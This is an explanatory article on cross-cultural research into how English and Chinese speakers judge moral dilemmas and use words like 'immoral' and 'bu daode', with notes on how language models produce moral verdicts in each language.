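# Moral judgement among English and Chinese speakers, and how to assess language models that judge in both languages

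## What is being compared: speakers, cultures and kinds of moral question

People whose first language is English answer some moral questions differently from people whose first language is Mandarin, Cantonese or another Chinese language. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek, often show a difference too. The same model can give different verdicts on a case when asked in English and in Chinese. Psychologists have compared the human answers since at least 1998, when two researchers studied American and Taiwanese responses to the same dilemmas, but research on the models is much more recent.

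*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), a study from University College London, gave 94 English and 94 Chinese adults scenarios about a runaway train, written in their own language. In one scenario, the train will hit five people on the main track unless the reader flips a switch to send it down a side track, where it will hit one person. In another, the only way to save the five is to push a large person off a footbridge into the train's path. After each scenario, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would judge the act morally acceptable, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they themselves would be to do it.

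The English participants gave higher answers than the Chinese participants when asked how likely they were to sacrifice one person, but the two groups gave similar answers when asked how many other people would find the act acceptable. Whether this is a moral disagreement depends on which answer one counts as the moral judgement. The statistical evidence for the contrast is also weak. Chance alone would produce a contrast at least this large about 4 times in 100 (p = 0.042), and the conventional cutoff is 5 in 100. The Chinese participants were also younger (27 on average, against 40), and about two thirds of them were women, compared with half of the English group.

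### Language, culture and country

The London researchers counted participants as English only if they spoke English as a first language, were born in England and had spent most of their lives there. They turned away seven native English speakers living in the UK whose background was not English. Chinese participants had to speak a Chinese language as their first language, have been born in mainland China, Hong Kong or Taiwan, and have spent most of their lives in one of those places. These rules produce clearly defined groups, but they also tie language, upbringing and place of residence together, so a difference between the groups could come from any of them.

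People who share a language often live in different countries and have different cultures. Chinese speakers live in mainland China, Hong Kong, Taiwan and Singapore, and in large communities in Vancouver, Kuala Lumpur and Sydney. They grow up under different governments and school systems, and with different religions. English speakers are at least as widely spread, and a Texan, a Dubliner and a Jamaican may share a first language but little of their culture. Many people also speak both languages. A Singaporean who speaks Mandarin to her grandmother and English at work belongs to both groups.

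Studies of "Chinese" participants have sampled quite different groups. Gold, Colman and Pulford (2014), in *Cultural differences in responses to real-life and hypothetical trolley problems*, recruited theirs mainly among students at the University of Leicester. The earlier work they review includes one experiment on Chinese immigrants to the United States, run in English, and one on people in Taiwan. People who have moved abroad, whether to study or for good, may differ from those who stayed, and people's judgements can shift when they read a problem in a language they learned later (the foreign-language effect). To address this, Gold and her co-authors included foreign students who were neither Chinese nor native English speakers in an experiment run wholly in English. The Chinese students made different choices from that group as well, which makes it harder to attribute the result to studying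 abroad or reading in a second language, but does not show what about being Chinese mattered.

Moral judgement also varies among people of the same generation who live in the same city and speak the same language. Sixth Tone's *The Other Side of the Tracks* (2019) describes research by Kaiping Peng and Li Liu on Beijing undergraduates. The students first rated how far they agreed with traditional views, such as that obeying one's elders is the best way to avoid mistakes. Those who agreed more gave personal relationships more weight in moral scenarios. The samples were small and mostly female, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

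When someone asks a language model a question in Chinese, the language may be the model's only evidence about who they are, and it does not show whether they are in Chengdu, Taipei or Toronto.

### Four questions about one act

Researchers have asked about the same act in at least four ways: whether it is wrong, whether it is permissible, whether the respondent would do it, and whether other people would accept it. The answers may not reflect a single underlying opinion, though much of the literature treats them as if they do.

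A second experiment by Gold and colleagues shows that people may say they would do something they consider morally wrong. They gave 55 British and 45 Chinese students a case like the side-track one, each group in its own language. When asked whether they would pull the lever, 76% of the British and 64% of the Chinese students said yes. When asked whether pulling it was morally wrong, 45% of the British and 36% of the Chinese students said yes. The Chinese students were therefore less willing to pull the lever but, if anything, also less inclined to call it wrong. Neither difference is statistically secure. The difference in willingness is right at the conventional threshold for significance, and the difference in wrongness could easily be due to chance. But the percentages alone imply that at least 12 of the 55 British students said both that they would pull the lever and that doing so was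 morally wrong, so those students cannot have treated the two questions as equivalent.

The philosophers Kahane and Shackel (2010) explain why in *Methodological Issues in the Neuroscience of Moral Judgement*. People answering a "would" question are predicting their own behaviour, and a squeamish person may believe that she ought to push the man off the footbridge but know that she could not bring herself to do it. They cite an experiment on footbridge-type cases in which 69% of participants judged the act wrong, leaving 31% who did not, but only 8% said they would do it. This gap is in the opposite direction to the one among the British students, so no correction factor can convert one kind of answer into the other.

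The choice of question can also change how much a consideration seems to matter. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 participants answered either "Is it acceptable to" or "Would you do" across a set of dilemmas. Participants' closeness to the potential victim affected their choice of action more than their judgement. If English and Chinese speakers differ over family, a "would you" question might therefore show a larger difference than an "is it acceptable" question put to the same people.

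"Wrong" and "impermissible" are synonyms for many acts, but not when somebody uses a right badly. *Within your rights*, by Murray, Jiménez-Leal and Amaya, reports four experiments with 1,438 people in all. In one case, an airline passenger refuses a request to change seats so that two newlyweds can sit together. On average, participants rated this sort of behaviour as bad but permissible. Their views about people's rights predicted whether they called an act permissible, while their views about the person's character predicted whether they called it wrong. Kahane and Shackel point out that calling an act permissible also leaves open whether it is required and whether the alternative is permissible too.

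These distinctions may not matter much when the act is killing somebody. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal (2017), in *It's not right but it's permitted*, describe an earlier study that found only small effects of wording and concluded that such effects do not undermine research on moral judgement. Their own experiment, with 660 participants, found modest shifts. People judged the sacrifice more harshly when asked what the agent should do, or which action was best, than when asked whether the act was wrong or impermissible. Telling participants whether the act was legal affected all the answers, and it affected answers about whether the act was "impermissible" nearly twice as much as those using any other term.

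When a survey compares speakers of two languages, a translator has to choose the word for the moral judgement, and a mistake in that choice can by itself produce an apparent cultural difference. Gold and colleagues describe a survey in which 81% of Americans but only 52% of Chinese participants favoured flipping the switch. The Americans had answered whether one "should" flip it, but the Chinese participants had answered whether flipping it was "morally permissible". *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* cites the same two percentages eleven years later but describes them as the shares of people "choosing to act", which is a third question.

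"Would others accept it?" is another kind of question, because answering it means estimating public opinion, and a person can do that correctly while disagreeing with the public. The London researchers suspect that their Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove. This is speculative, as they acknowledge, because their study did not measure that weight.

### What "utilitarian" and "deontological" mean

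The two train scenarios come from philosophy, where the vehicle is usually a trolley. Psychologists call them the switch case and the footbridge case. Both are sacrificial dilemmas, in which one person can be harmed to save several others. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the man, although the numbers of people harmed and saved are the same.

Utilitarianism is the theory that an act is right if and only if it produces the greatest total wellbeing. Deontological theories hold that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, can violate a duty even when they lead to a better result. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) explains that psychologists also apply these names to people's answers to trolley problems, calling a judgement "utilitarian" if it supports pulling the lever or pushing the man and "deontological" if it opposes doing so.

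These labels describe a person's answers, which don't by themselves show what moral theory the person holds. If someone would push the man to save five, Kahane and Shackel suggest asking whether she would also push him to save only two, as a strict utilitarian should. She is not a utilitarian if she refuses, or if she believes that one must never lie or break a promise, or that her own family comes first. Nearly all deontologists accept that a duty not to harm gives way when enough lives are at stake, so a person who pushes may be a deontologist with a lower threshold than most. As of 2010, Kahane and Shackel knew of no participant in any reported experiment who had chosen the option with the best total outcome in every dilemma.

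Refusing to act doesn't prove that someone is following a moral rule either, because in the standard cases a person who would rather not get involved gives the same answer. Gawronski and Ng separate the two by changing the footbridge story: the man is already falling, his body will stop the trolley, and you could grab his arm. Someone who puts the norm against letting him die above the number of lives saved will grab it, while someone who prefers not to intervene will stand still. This matters for the comparison with China because some of the Chinese students who refused in Leicester wrote that they had no right to make the decision, and others that it was a matter of destiny. A yes-or-no refusal is therefore not enough to show that Chinese speakers are "more deontological".

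### How large is a difference?

Psychologists usually report the gap between two groups as an effect size, *d*. This is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread within the groups. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare studies that used different scales, as the statistics chapter *Effect Sizes* explains.

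Suppose two groups rate an act from 0 to 100, with means of 50 and 41 and a standard deviation of 30 in each. Then *d* = (50 − 41) / 30 = 0.3. If the answers in each group follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), two further figures follow:

- The two curves overlap by about 88%. The formula is 2Φ(−*d*/2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.
- A person picked at random from the higher group outscores a person picked at random from the lower group about 58% of the time. The formula is Φ(*d*/√2). Two identical groups would give 50%.

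Kim et al. (2022) call the second figure the probability of superiority. They describe it as one of several translations of *d* that Jacob Cohen, for whom *d* is named, proposed because even scientists find the raw number hard to interpret. A study by Schuetze and Yan (2023), *Psychology Faculty Overestimate the Magnitude of Cohen’s d Effect Sizes*, supports this. They asked 261 psychology faculty to judge by eye how much two curves overlap at a given *d*, and to estimate *d* from a given overlap. The faculty overestimated by half a standard deviation, which is more than the entire difference in the example.

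In the London train study, the gap in willingness to act was *d* = 0.28, averaged over all the scenarios, and the gap in expected approval was 0.10. On the same assumptions, a random English participant would give a higher likelihood of acting than a random Chinese participant about 58% of the time, and a higher estimate of public approval about 53% of the time. A person's group is therefore a poor predictor of their answer. The p-value for the 0.28 gap (below 0.001) may also be too low, because the test seems to treat each participant's four answers as if they came from four different people, which overstates the strength of the evidence from 188 participants.

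A *d* compares attitudes only if the scale works the same way in both languages, a condition known as measurement invariance. Two populations can also have opposite majority views even when *d* is small. If 53% of one population and 47% of another approve of an act, the populations differ only slightly, but a poll that reported only the majority view would show them on opposite sides.

### Where a model's verdict comes from

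Like that poll, a language model asked once returns a single answer. A model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word (or piece of a word) is. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text, spread very unevenly across several languages, adjusting its internal numbers until its predictions improve. Advice columns, sermons, court reports and forum quarrels all affect those numbers. Later, people or other models compare alternative answers, and the developers adjust the model to make the preferred kind more probable. When a user supplies a prompt containing the case, the question and any instructions, the model writes its reply one word at a time. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict. Each new word depends on all the words before it, so the reasoning can affect the verdict. The reasoning need not be in the same language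 as the prompt, so researchers distinguish the input language from the reasoning language. Word choice also usually involves some randomness, so a model can give two different verdicts on the same case when nothing has changed. An experimenter needs to know how often that happens before attributing a change of verdict to a change of language.

It is odd to ask a program that only returns text "Would you pull the lever?", because it will take no later action that its answer could predict. It can at least answer whether something is wrong, or what most people would say about it.

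### What people judge and what is right

Those last two questions are of different kinds. "Most people in Chengdu would call this wrong" is a descriptive claim that a good survey could confirm or refute, and it could be true even if the people of Chengdu were mistaken. "This is wrong" is a normative claim, which no survey can establish. Gawronski and Ng draw the same distinction between moral philosophers, who have looked for principles that could guide a person in a dilemma, and psychologists, who study which option people prefer and why.

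Getting from a description to a norm requires a further premise, such as that a community's own judgement settles what is right within it, or that a model ought to answer each person as that person's neighbours would. Either view may be defensible, but both are moral claims and need moral arguments. The same is true of the view that a model should give one verdict in every language.

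## "Immoral" and "bu daode": what counts as a moral matter

*Bu daode* (不道德) is the usual Chinese translation of "immoral". *Bu* means "not", and *daode* is the everyday word for morality. But native speakers of the two languages apply these words differently. When researchers asked students in Canada and Australia whether killing a person is immoral, 81% said yes. In Beijing, 42% of students called it *bu daode*. For spitting in the street, the figures were 11% and 70%.

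*Immorality East and West* (Buchtel, Guan and colleagues, 2015) reports these figures from the second of its three studies on how people use the two words. If the words cover different acts, a survey that asks "Is this immoral?" in English and in Chinese asks two different questions, so the answers may differ even where people agree about the act.

### What comes to mind first

In the first study, university students completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…" in English or Chinese. There were 83 students in Vancouver, 88 in Melbourne, 160 in Hong Kong, 182 in Shanghai and 99 in Beijing. The researchers sorted the students' 1,259 examples into 46 categories and counted how often each came up.

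Stealing was the most common answer in Vancouver and Melbourne, followed by harming others. Killing made up 8% of the Vancouver examples and 4% of the Melbourne ones, which put it in the top ten in both cities, but the Chinese students hardly ever mentioned it. In Shanghai the most common answers were littering (8%) and spitting in the street (7%), and the top ten also included not giving up one's seat on the bus. The Beijing list was less about manners. Neglecting duties to one's parents, betrayal, adultery, and breaking laws or rules of public civility each made up about 6%. The Beijing top ten included talking loudly but not spitting.

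Lists like these show which examples come to mind first, but a word can also cover many that don't. So in the second study the researchers gave new students a fixed list of 26 acts, drawn from the most common answers, and asked them to label each one "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" or "not wrong at all". They were 191 Western students (in Vancouver and Melbourne), 188 students in Hong Kong and 101 in Beijing. The table shows the share who chose "immoral", or bu daode, for eight of the acts.

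| Act | Western | Hong Kong | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spitting in the street | 11% | 42% | 70% |
| Talking and laughing loudly in public | 2% | 14% | 60% |
| Being disrespectful to one's parents | 30% | 59% | 74% |
| Having casual sex with many people | 17% | 76% | 64% |
| Betraying a friend | 68% | 80% | 79% |
| Cheating on one's spouse | 83% | 92% | 79% |
| Stealing | 83% | 72% | 56% |
| Killing a person | 81% | 75% | 42% |

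The Canadians and Australians did not differ significantly on any of the 26 acts, but the Western and Beijing students differed significantly on 15. Some of these gaps are very large by the standards of this field. In a group with equal numbers of Western and Beijing students, guessing that everyone who calls spitting immoral is from Beijing and everyone else is Western would be right about 80% of the time. With the willingness ratings from the London train study, even the best guessing rule would be right only about 56% of the time, if the answers follow bell curves.

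### Why killing is not "bu daode" for many students

The Beijing students considered killing wrong. The 58% who did not call it bu daode all chose "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word", and no student chose "not wrong at all". In the third study, Chinese participants rated the harm of killing at 5.86 on average and Americans rated it at 5.97, on a scale where 6 meant extremely harmful.

English has words that work this way too. Hardly anyone would give murder as an example of rude behaviour, because "rude" is far too weak. Buchtel and colleagues suggest that bu daode is similar, and that many of the students may see killing as a matter for the law and too extreme to be about morality. This is a guess, since the researchers did not ask the students for their reasons. The label was also about the *best* word, so a student could choose it and still believe that killing is bu daode.

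The most common Western answer about spitting was that it is wrong but not immoral, so most of the disagreement with the Beijing students was about the label "immoral". For talking loudly in public and for casual sex with many people, the most common Western answer was "not wrong at all", while most of the Beijing students called both acts bu daode, so translating "immoral" differently would not remove the disagreement.

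### Hong Kong: the same word, different answers

The students in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing all answered the same question in Chinese. If the Chinese word alone produced the mainland answers, it should have produced similar ones in Hong Kong.

It did not. One way to compare two cities is to correlate how often each of the 46 categories came up in them. A correlation of 1 means that the frequencies rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Hong Kong's lists correlated at 0.58 with Melbourne's and 0.40 with Vancouver's, but only at 0.22 with Beijing's and 0.15 with Shanghai's. In the sorting task, Hong Kong was about halfway between the Western and Beijing students, differing by an average of 14 percentage points from the former and 15 from the latter.

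So the written word can't explain everything, and the society people grew up in must matter too. Buchtel and colleagues point to Hong Kong's mixed Chinese and Western heritage, especially in moral education. Religion may also play a part. In the second study, 29% of the Hong Kong students were Christian, compared with 8% in Beijing and more than a third in Canada and Australia.

The result is not decisive, though. The correlations are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.12 to 0.62 for Hong Kong and Vancouver and −0.08 to 0.48 for Hong Kong and Beijing, so they overlap heavily. The same word can also mean different things in different communities, as "pants" does in London and New York. Hong Kong students, many of whom also know English, may use bu daode in a sense closer to "immoral". In that case meaning and culture have shifted together, and the comparison cannot separate them.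 A cleaner test would assign bilingual Hong Kong students at random to answer in English or in Chinese, which would hold upbringing constant while the language changed.

### Harmful or uncivilised

Perhaps Chinese speakers also reserve their word for harmful acts, but consider spitting and littering more harmful because the whole of society suffers from them. The third study tested this with 128 Americans and 165 mainland Chinese recruited online, along with 150 students in Beijing. Participants sorted the 26 acts as before, then rated how harmful and how uncivilised each was on six-point scales.

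For each participant, the researchers took the average harm rating of the acts that participant labelled "immoral" and subtracted the average for the acts they labelled wrong but not immoral. They did the same with the incivility ratings. Both groups rated their "immoral" acts higher on both scales. Among the American participants the gap was 1.65 points for harm and 0.69 for incivility, while among the Chinese participants it was 0.36 for harm and 0.84 for incivility.

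A comparison across acts showed a similar pattern. The more harmful Americans found an act on average, the more of them called it immoral (a correlation of 0.92). Among the Chinese participants, use of bu daode correlated much more strongly with incivility (0.83) than with harm (0.27). Yet the two groups largely agreed on which acts were harmful (0.80). This is evidence against the idea that Chinese speakers have the same concept of immorality as Americans but a different view of what hurts people.

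The Chinese result would be less informative if *bu daode* (immoral) and *bu wenming* (不文明, uncivilised or uncultured) were near-synonyms, because participants would then be giving much the same opinion twice. Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018) studied this in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*. They asked people for at least five examples of either immoral or uncultured behaviour. In China, 57 people gave examples of *bu daode* and 65 of *bu wenming*. In the United States, 60 people gave examples of "immoral" behaviour and 49 of "uncultured" behaviour. A third sample answered in Lithuanian.

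The two Chinese lists shared seven of their ten most common answers, and being loud, littering and spitting were the top three on both. The American top tens shared one act, stealing. The Lithuanian ones shared three, so English speakers are not alone in separating the two ideas. Killing appeared on 82% of the American lists of immoral acts and on one Chinese list of bu daode acts.

Dranseika and colleagues also measured, for each of 39 acts, the gap between the percentage of people who listed it as immoral and the percentage who listed it as uncultured. The median gap was 6.7 percentage points in the United States and 1.8 in China. Acts that nobody in a country listed under either heading count as gaps of zero, which lowers both medians, China's proportionally more. Without those acts, the medians are about 12.2 and 3.6, so the gap is still larger in the United States.

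The choice of the English word "uncultured" is a bigger worry. It made Americans think of swearing, farting, nose-picking and burping, which are mostly failings of personal manners. The Chinese examples of bu wenming were more often things people inflict on strangers, such as litter, noise and queue-jumping. "Uncivilised" might have produced a different American list. Buchtel and colleagues used that word, and their American participants rated killing 5.02 out of 6 for incivility, while their Chinese participants rated it only 3.95. The American incivility ratings also correlated at 0.75 with the share who called an act immoral. Part of the wide gap in English may therefore come from the word "uncultured" rather than from a sharp distinction that English speakers make between immoral acts and other bad behaviour.

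### Ritual propriety and law

Both research teams trace the Chinese pattern to Confucianism, and in particular to *li* (禮), usually translated as "ritual" or "ritual propriety". Li covers ceremonies, customs, etiquette and much of what English speakers would call morals, and early Confucian texts do not separate these. Under li, people should act with decorum and respect in every role and situation. They should always be attentive, though the right gesture depends on the occasion. Practising courtesy refines a person's own character. On this view, small daily acts are good evidence of a person's character, and rudeness is itself a moral failing.

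Confucians contrasted li with *fa* (law). People were to learn li through education and their leaders' example, while the state was to enforce the law by punishment. This may be one reason murder so rarely comes to mind as an example of bu daode. Someone who kills has departed so far from decent conduct that people hardly think to ask how refined his character is.

Dranseika and colleagues looked for other Chinese terms that might match "immoral" better. They asked 58 people for examples of *bu hefa* (illegal) behaviour. The answers included stealing (88%), rape (40%) and killing (33%), and four of the top ten acts were also in the American top ten for "immoral". They asked another 52 people about *bu lunli*, a term for violations of ethics with roots in the idea of human relationships. Insults, fighting, adultery and neglect of one's parents were prominent among the answers, and only stealing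 and adultery overlapped with the American top ten. None of these Chinese terms reproduced the American list, and the closest was the word for "illegal". It may have been the closest because the law prohibits the worst moral wrongs anyway. Dranseika and colleagues also mention the possibility, which they connect with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, that the modern Western idea of morality is itself modelled on law.

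The Confucian explanation fits the lists, but none of these studies tested it by comparing people who are more and less attached to Confucian ideas. Hong Kong shares much of the Confucian inheritance, yet its students answered differently from those on the mainland. Recent schooling might explain as much as ancient texts do. The Chinese education ministry's regulations on moral education task schools with forming citizens with "public morality and civilized behavior and customs". Buchtel and colleagues treat such policies as a continuation of Confucian moral education, but a student could learn to associate the two words from these lessons whether or not the lessons are Confucian in origin.

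### Moral rules and conventions

Studies of what people call immoral can't show how seriously they take an act. For that, psychologists use a test associated with Elliot Turiel, who distinguished moral rules, such as not hitting people, from conventions, such as not eating with one's hands. The researcher asks whether an act would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in a country where everyone accepted it. People who answer yes to both are treating the rule against it as moral. Turiel and his followers hold that people everywhere draw this distinction and connect moral rules with harm and unfairness.

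In *Beyond the moral domain*, Berniūnas, Silius and Dranseika (2020) gave a version of the test, without the word daode, to 566 students at Liaoning University in north-east China, 84% of them women. Each student read three short scenarios of one type and said whether each act was wrong, whether it would still be wrong if their society and people they respected thought otherwise, and whether it would still be wrong in a country where everyone thought otherwise. The researchers counted three yeses as a strong conviction.

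By this measure, 87% had a strong conviction about spitting at a bus stop and 67% about swearing on the phone in a restaurant full of children. The figures were in the same range for copying answers in an exam (72%) and cheating in a marathon (77%), but higher for mocking a disabled person (95%). Only 48% had a strong conviction about talking loudly on a bus. Most students thought it wrong whatever their own society said, but fewer would extend the rule to other countries.

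The figures for spitting and swearing were high even though the students never saw the word bu daode, so the concern with public civility is not just an effect of vocabulary. But the data do not require Berniūnas and colleagues' further suggestion that a clear-cut line between morality and convention may be a product of Western ethics and the English language. Their students did not treat all customs as binding everywhere. Only 39% had a strong conviction about an intern who ignored an instruction to dress professionally, and 5% about a woman in revealing clothes. These results fit a distinction much like Turiel's, with breaches of public civility counted among the serious offences. An earlier study by Yau and Smetana, which Berniūnas and colleagues acknowledge, found that preschool children in Hong Kong separate moral rules from conventions.

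A follower of Turiel might also deny that spitting is merely a matter of convention, since it can spread disease and leaves a mess for other people. The Liaoning students partly agreed. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement was 5.66 that spitting disregards others' interests and is unfair, and 4.59 that it causes suffering. They agreed more strongly that it was uncivilised, at 6.48. Across all the scenarios, how uncivilised an act seemed was the best predictor of strong conviction, with a regression coefficient of 0.51, compared with 0.31 for harm. The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is not certain, but harm clearly predicted conviction too.

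The Liaoning study had no Western participants. In *Moralization East and West* (2022), the same three researchers gave a version of the test to Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants. Only the Chinese participants strongly moralised uncultured behaviour. They were also slightly more inclined than the others to moralise in the domains that Western psychologists usually count as moral. This counts against the idea that Chinese speakers care about manners instead of harm. The researchers describe the overall results as mixed, partly because purity was important in all three groups.

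### Is "bu daode" the right translation?

Before running their studies, Buchtel and colleagues checked the translation of "immoral" with 47 bilingual Chinese undergraduates in Hong Kong. They asked 16 of the students to translate the word, and 15 wrote bu daode while the other wrote a variation on it. The remaining 31 were given a choice between bu daode and a word closer to "evil", and all chose bu daode. Dictionaries and official texts on moral education also pair the two terms.

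Silius, Berniūnas and Dranseika (2017), in *"Bu daode" Behavior in China and West*, accept that bilinguals use "immoral" and "bu daode" as equivalents and that their meanings overlap, but argue that there is already enough evidence to reject treating the two moral domains as the same. They also object that psychologists usually take the English category as given and ask what Chinese speakers put into it, and hardly ever start from "daode" and ask which American rules belong there.

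Dranseika and colleagues also argue that a translation should preserve a word's contrasts with other words, because people understand the word partly through them. English speakers, they argue, contrast "immoral" with "bad-mannered", and if bu daode and bu wenming mostly apply to the same acts, the Chinese pair can't express that contrast. They therefore deny that "immoral" and bu daode name the same concept, even if no better translation exists.

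The bilingual test shows that bu daode is the closest ordinary Chinese word to "immoral", or at least the one that bilingual students choose, but it does not show that the two words apply to the same acts. A translator may reasonably choose a word whose typical examples differ if every alternative is worse. The critics' lists show that the typical examples differ a great deal, and the sorting task shows that the difference persists when everyone considers the same acts. But neither shows that Chinese speakers lack the idea of a serious wrong that holds whatever the authorities say, and the Liaoning students plainly had that idea.

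It is still unclear whether the two words play the same role in people's lives. If they do, calling an act bu daode in China should have much the same consequences as calling it immoral in America, such as a wish to avoid the person who did it. Buchtel and colleagues cite some evidence for this from a 2013 study by Linda Skitka and others, which used the same translation of "moral" and found that people's moral convictions predicted support for social ostracism to a similar degree in the two countries. But they also remark that it would be strange if people shunned a murderer less than someone who spits in the street. They consider it possible that no single category of moral rules exists in every culture.

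A person asked in Chinese whether a killing is bu daode may answer "no" because they think it is permissible, or because they think it is a crime and bu daode is too weak a word. Researchers who want to know whether people condemn the act need to ask whether it is wrong, or offer "wrong, but not bu daode" as a separate answer. Otherwise they could count a Chinese speaker who condemns pushing the man off the footbridge as approving of it.

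## Sacrificing one person to save several

Psychologists often put trolley problems to students or internet volunteers. *Chinese and Westerners Respond Differently to the Trolley Dilemmas* (Tännsjö and Ahlenius, 2012) instead reports a survey of 3,000 randomly selected people in the United States, Russia and China. In this survey, mentioned above, 81% of American, 63% of Russian and 52% of Chinese participants favoured flipping the switch. Fewer people in each country favoured pushing the man off the footbridge, and the gap between American (39%) and Chinese (22%) participants was smaller. About 1,000 people answered in each country, so chance is not a plausible explanation of either American-Chinese gap.

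The weakness is that the question used "should" for the Americans and Russians but "morally permissible" for the Chinese, which is why Gold and colleagues consider the results hard to interpret. This difference probably made the gap look smaller than it is, because saying that someone should do something is a stronger claim than saying that he may, so the Chinese participants had a question that was easier to agree with. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's experiment supports this, since people judged the sacrifice more harshly when asked what the agent should do. The argument assumes that the Chinese phrase for "morally permissible" is as easy to agree with as the English one, which is far from certain given the problems with *bu daode*.

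### Two studies that found no difference

Two studies published in 2011 got the opposite result. *In defense of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (Moore, Lee and colleagues, 2011) compared 35 students at Princeton with 41 at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, testing each group in its own language. Each student read 24 stories in which killing one person would save several others, and judged whether the killing was "morally appropriate". In one story, most of a submarine's crew are running out of air after an explosion, and they can survive only by opening a hatch that will crush an unconscious colleague. The Hong Kong students approved less often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08).

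That is not evidence that the two groups agree. The researchers sorted the dilemmas into eight types, and approval was lower in Hong Kong for all eight, though these are not eight independent confirmations because they come from the same people. Averaged over the types, the Princeton students approved about 60% of the time and the Hong Kong students about 50%. The effect size was roughly *d* = 0.41, larger than the 0.28 in the London train study. The analysis included only 74 students, and a study that small would miss a true difference of this size more often than not.

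The results are better evidence that the two groups respond to the same features of a case. Students in both places approved more of the killing when it was indirect, when their own lives were also at stake, and when the victim would have died anyway.

The other 2011 result comes from an experiment by the legal scholar John Mikhail, which Gold and colleagues describe. He asked Chinese immigrants to the United States, in English, whether turning the trolley was morally permissible, and their answers did not differ from those of other participants. Living in America or answering in a second language could have brought their answers closer to American ones, so this result has little bearing on people who live in China and answer in Chinese. In the 1998 comparison of Americans and Taiwanese, the two researchers varied the trolley problem in 25 ways and found that the same considerations mattered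 most in both places, but they did not directly compare the shares of each group who favoured sacrificing one person to save several.

### Meals for orphans

Nobody in these studies gained or lost anything from the participants' answers. To find out what people do when the losses are real, Gold and colleagues used lost meals rather than deaths in their first experiment. They recruited 45 British, 61 Chinese and 63 other foreign participants through the University of Leicester. Participants first read about a children's home in northern Uganda, with photographs and short biographies of some of the children. The researchers had set aside 30 pence for each child, enough for one meal.

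Each participant then watched a ball move across a computer screen towards photographs of five children, who would each lose a meal if it hit them. The participant had 11 seconds to click a switch that would send the ball towards a single child, who would lose a meal instead. The researchers actually deducted the lost meals from their donation.

Eighty percent of the British participants clicked the switch, compared with 69% of the other foreigners and 49% of the Chinese. The Chinese participants differed significantly from both other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Women made up 54 of the 61 Chinese participants, but gender did not predict who clicked.

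Afterwards, participants rated how right or wrong it was to switch, from 1 to 9. The Chinese ratings were 1.4 points lower than the British ones, after adjusting for age and gender. Nearly a third of the Chinese participants chose "neutral", compared with 4% of the British, and some of that may reflect a habit of choosing the middle of a scale. Among those who took a side, 70% of the British and 48% of the Chinese judged switching to be right. So in this experiment, the two groups differed about as much in their judgements as in their actions. But some participants may have adjusted their opinion to fit what they had just done.

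The time limit is a more serious worry, because the researchers counted anyone who had not clicked within 11 seconds as declining to act, and the Chinese participants were reading in a second language. In the second experiment, the 100 participants read the scenarios in their own language with no time limit. The scenarios included the familiar train case, a description of the orphan experiment, and a game show in which pressing a button makes one contestant lose £100 so that five others keep theirs.

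| Scenario | British who would act | Chinese who would act | British who call acting morally wrong | Chinese who call acting morally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orphans | 91% | 73% | 31% | 36% |
| Train | 76% | 64% | 45% | 36% |
| Game show | 64% | 33% | 15% | 16% |

In every scenario, fewer Chinese than British participants would act. The evidence for a difference is weakest in the train scenario, where the p-value is 0.051 after adjusting for age and gender, and about 0.19 in a plain comparison of the two percentages. Gold and colleagues point out that the gap is widest for the game show, where only money is at stake, but with samples this small, the difference between a 12-point gap and a 30-point gap could be due to chance.

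The two groups' judgements of whether acting would be morally wrong did not differ significantly in any scenario. Gold and colleagues conclude that the main cultural difference is in behaviour, and that earlier researchers missed it because they had asked only for moral judgements.

### Surveys in more than forty countries

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) analysed the answers of 70,000 people, at least 200 from each country, to three traditional trolley problems. They answered between 2017 and 2019 on Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had built to study self-driving cars. The problems were the switch case, the footbridge case and a third called the loop, in which the side track leads back to the main one and the trolley stops only because it hits the person on the side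 track. The website asked in ten languages what "the man in blue" should do, so Chinese and English speakers answered the same question, as far as translation allows.

In all 42 countries, people endorsed flipping the switch most often (81% on average across countries), the loop next (72%) and the push least (51%). So English and Chinese speakers seem to rank the cases in the same order, but differ in how many endorse each sacrifice. Endorsement was lowest in mainland China among the ten Asian countries and territories, and highest in the United States among countries in the Americas.

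Awad and colleagues warn that researchers who compare only Americans and mainland Chinese will overestimate the difference between East and West, because Americans are among the Western populations most willing to endorse sacrifice and mainland Chinese are among the least willing in the East. The mainland figure also can't be used for Chinese speakers in general, since Hong Kong and Singapore both ranked above Taiwan, and Taiwan ranked above the mainland.

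The visitors chose to take part, and they were not typical of their countries. Of the roughly 20,000 who described themselves in an optional survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. The visitors also seem to have been unusually willing to sacrifice one person to save several. Across the 42 countries, an average of 51% endorsed pushing the man, compared with 39% of the randomly selected Americans in Tännsjö and Ahlenius's survey. Visitors from mainland China who found an American university's website may be even less typical. The Chinese figure is low even so, but it is hard to say how low it would be in a random sample.

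Bago, Kovacs and colleagues collected answers from 27,502 people through laboratories in 45 countries for *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022). The sample included 1,677 people in China, 3,611 in the United States and 865 in Britain. The researchers told participants to judge whether an action was morally acceptable, not whether they or anyone else would do it. According to Gawronski and Ng, people in all 45 countries were more inclined to accept sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case, which agrees with the Moral Machine data.

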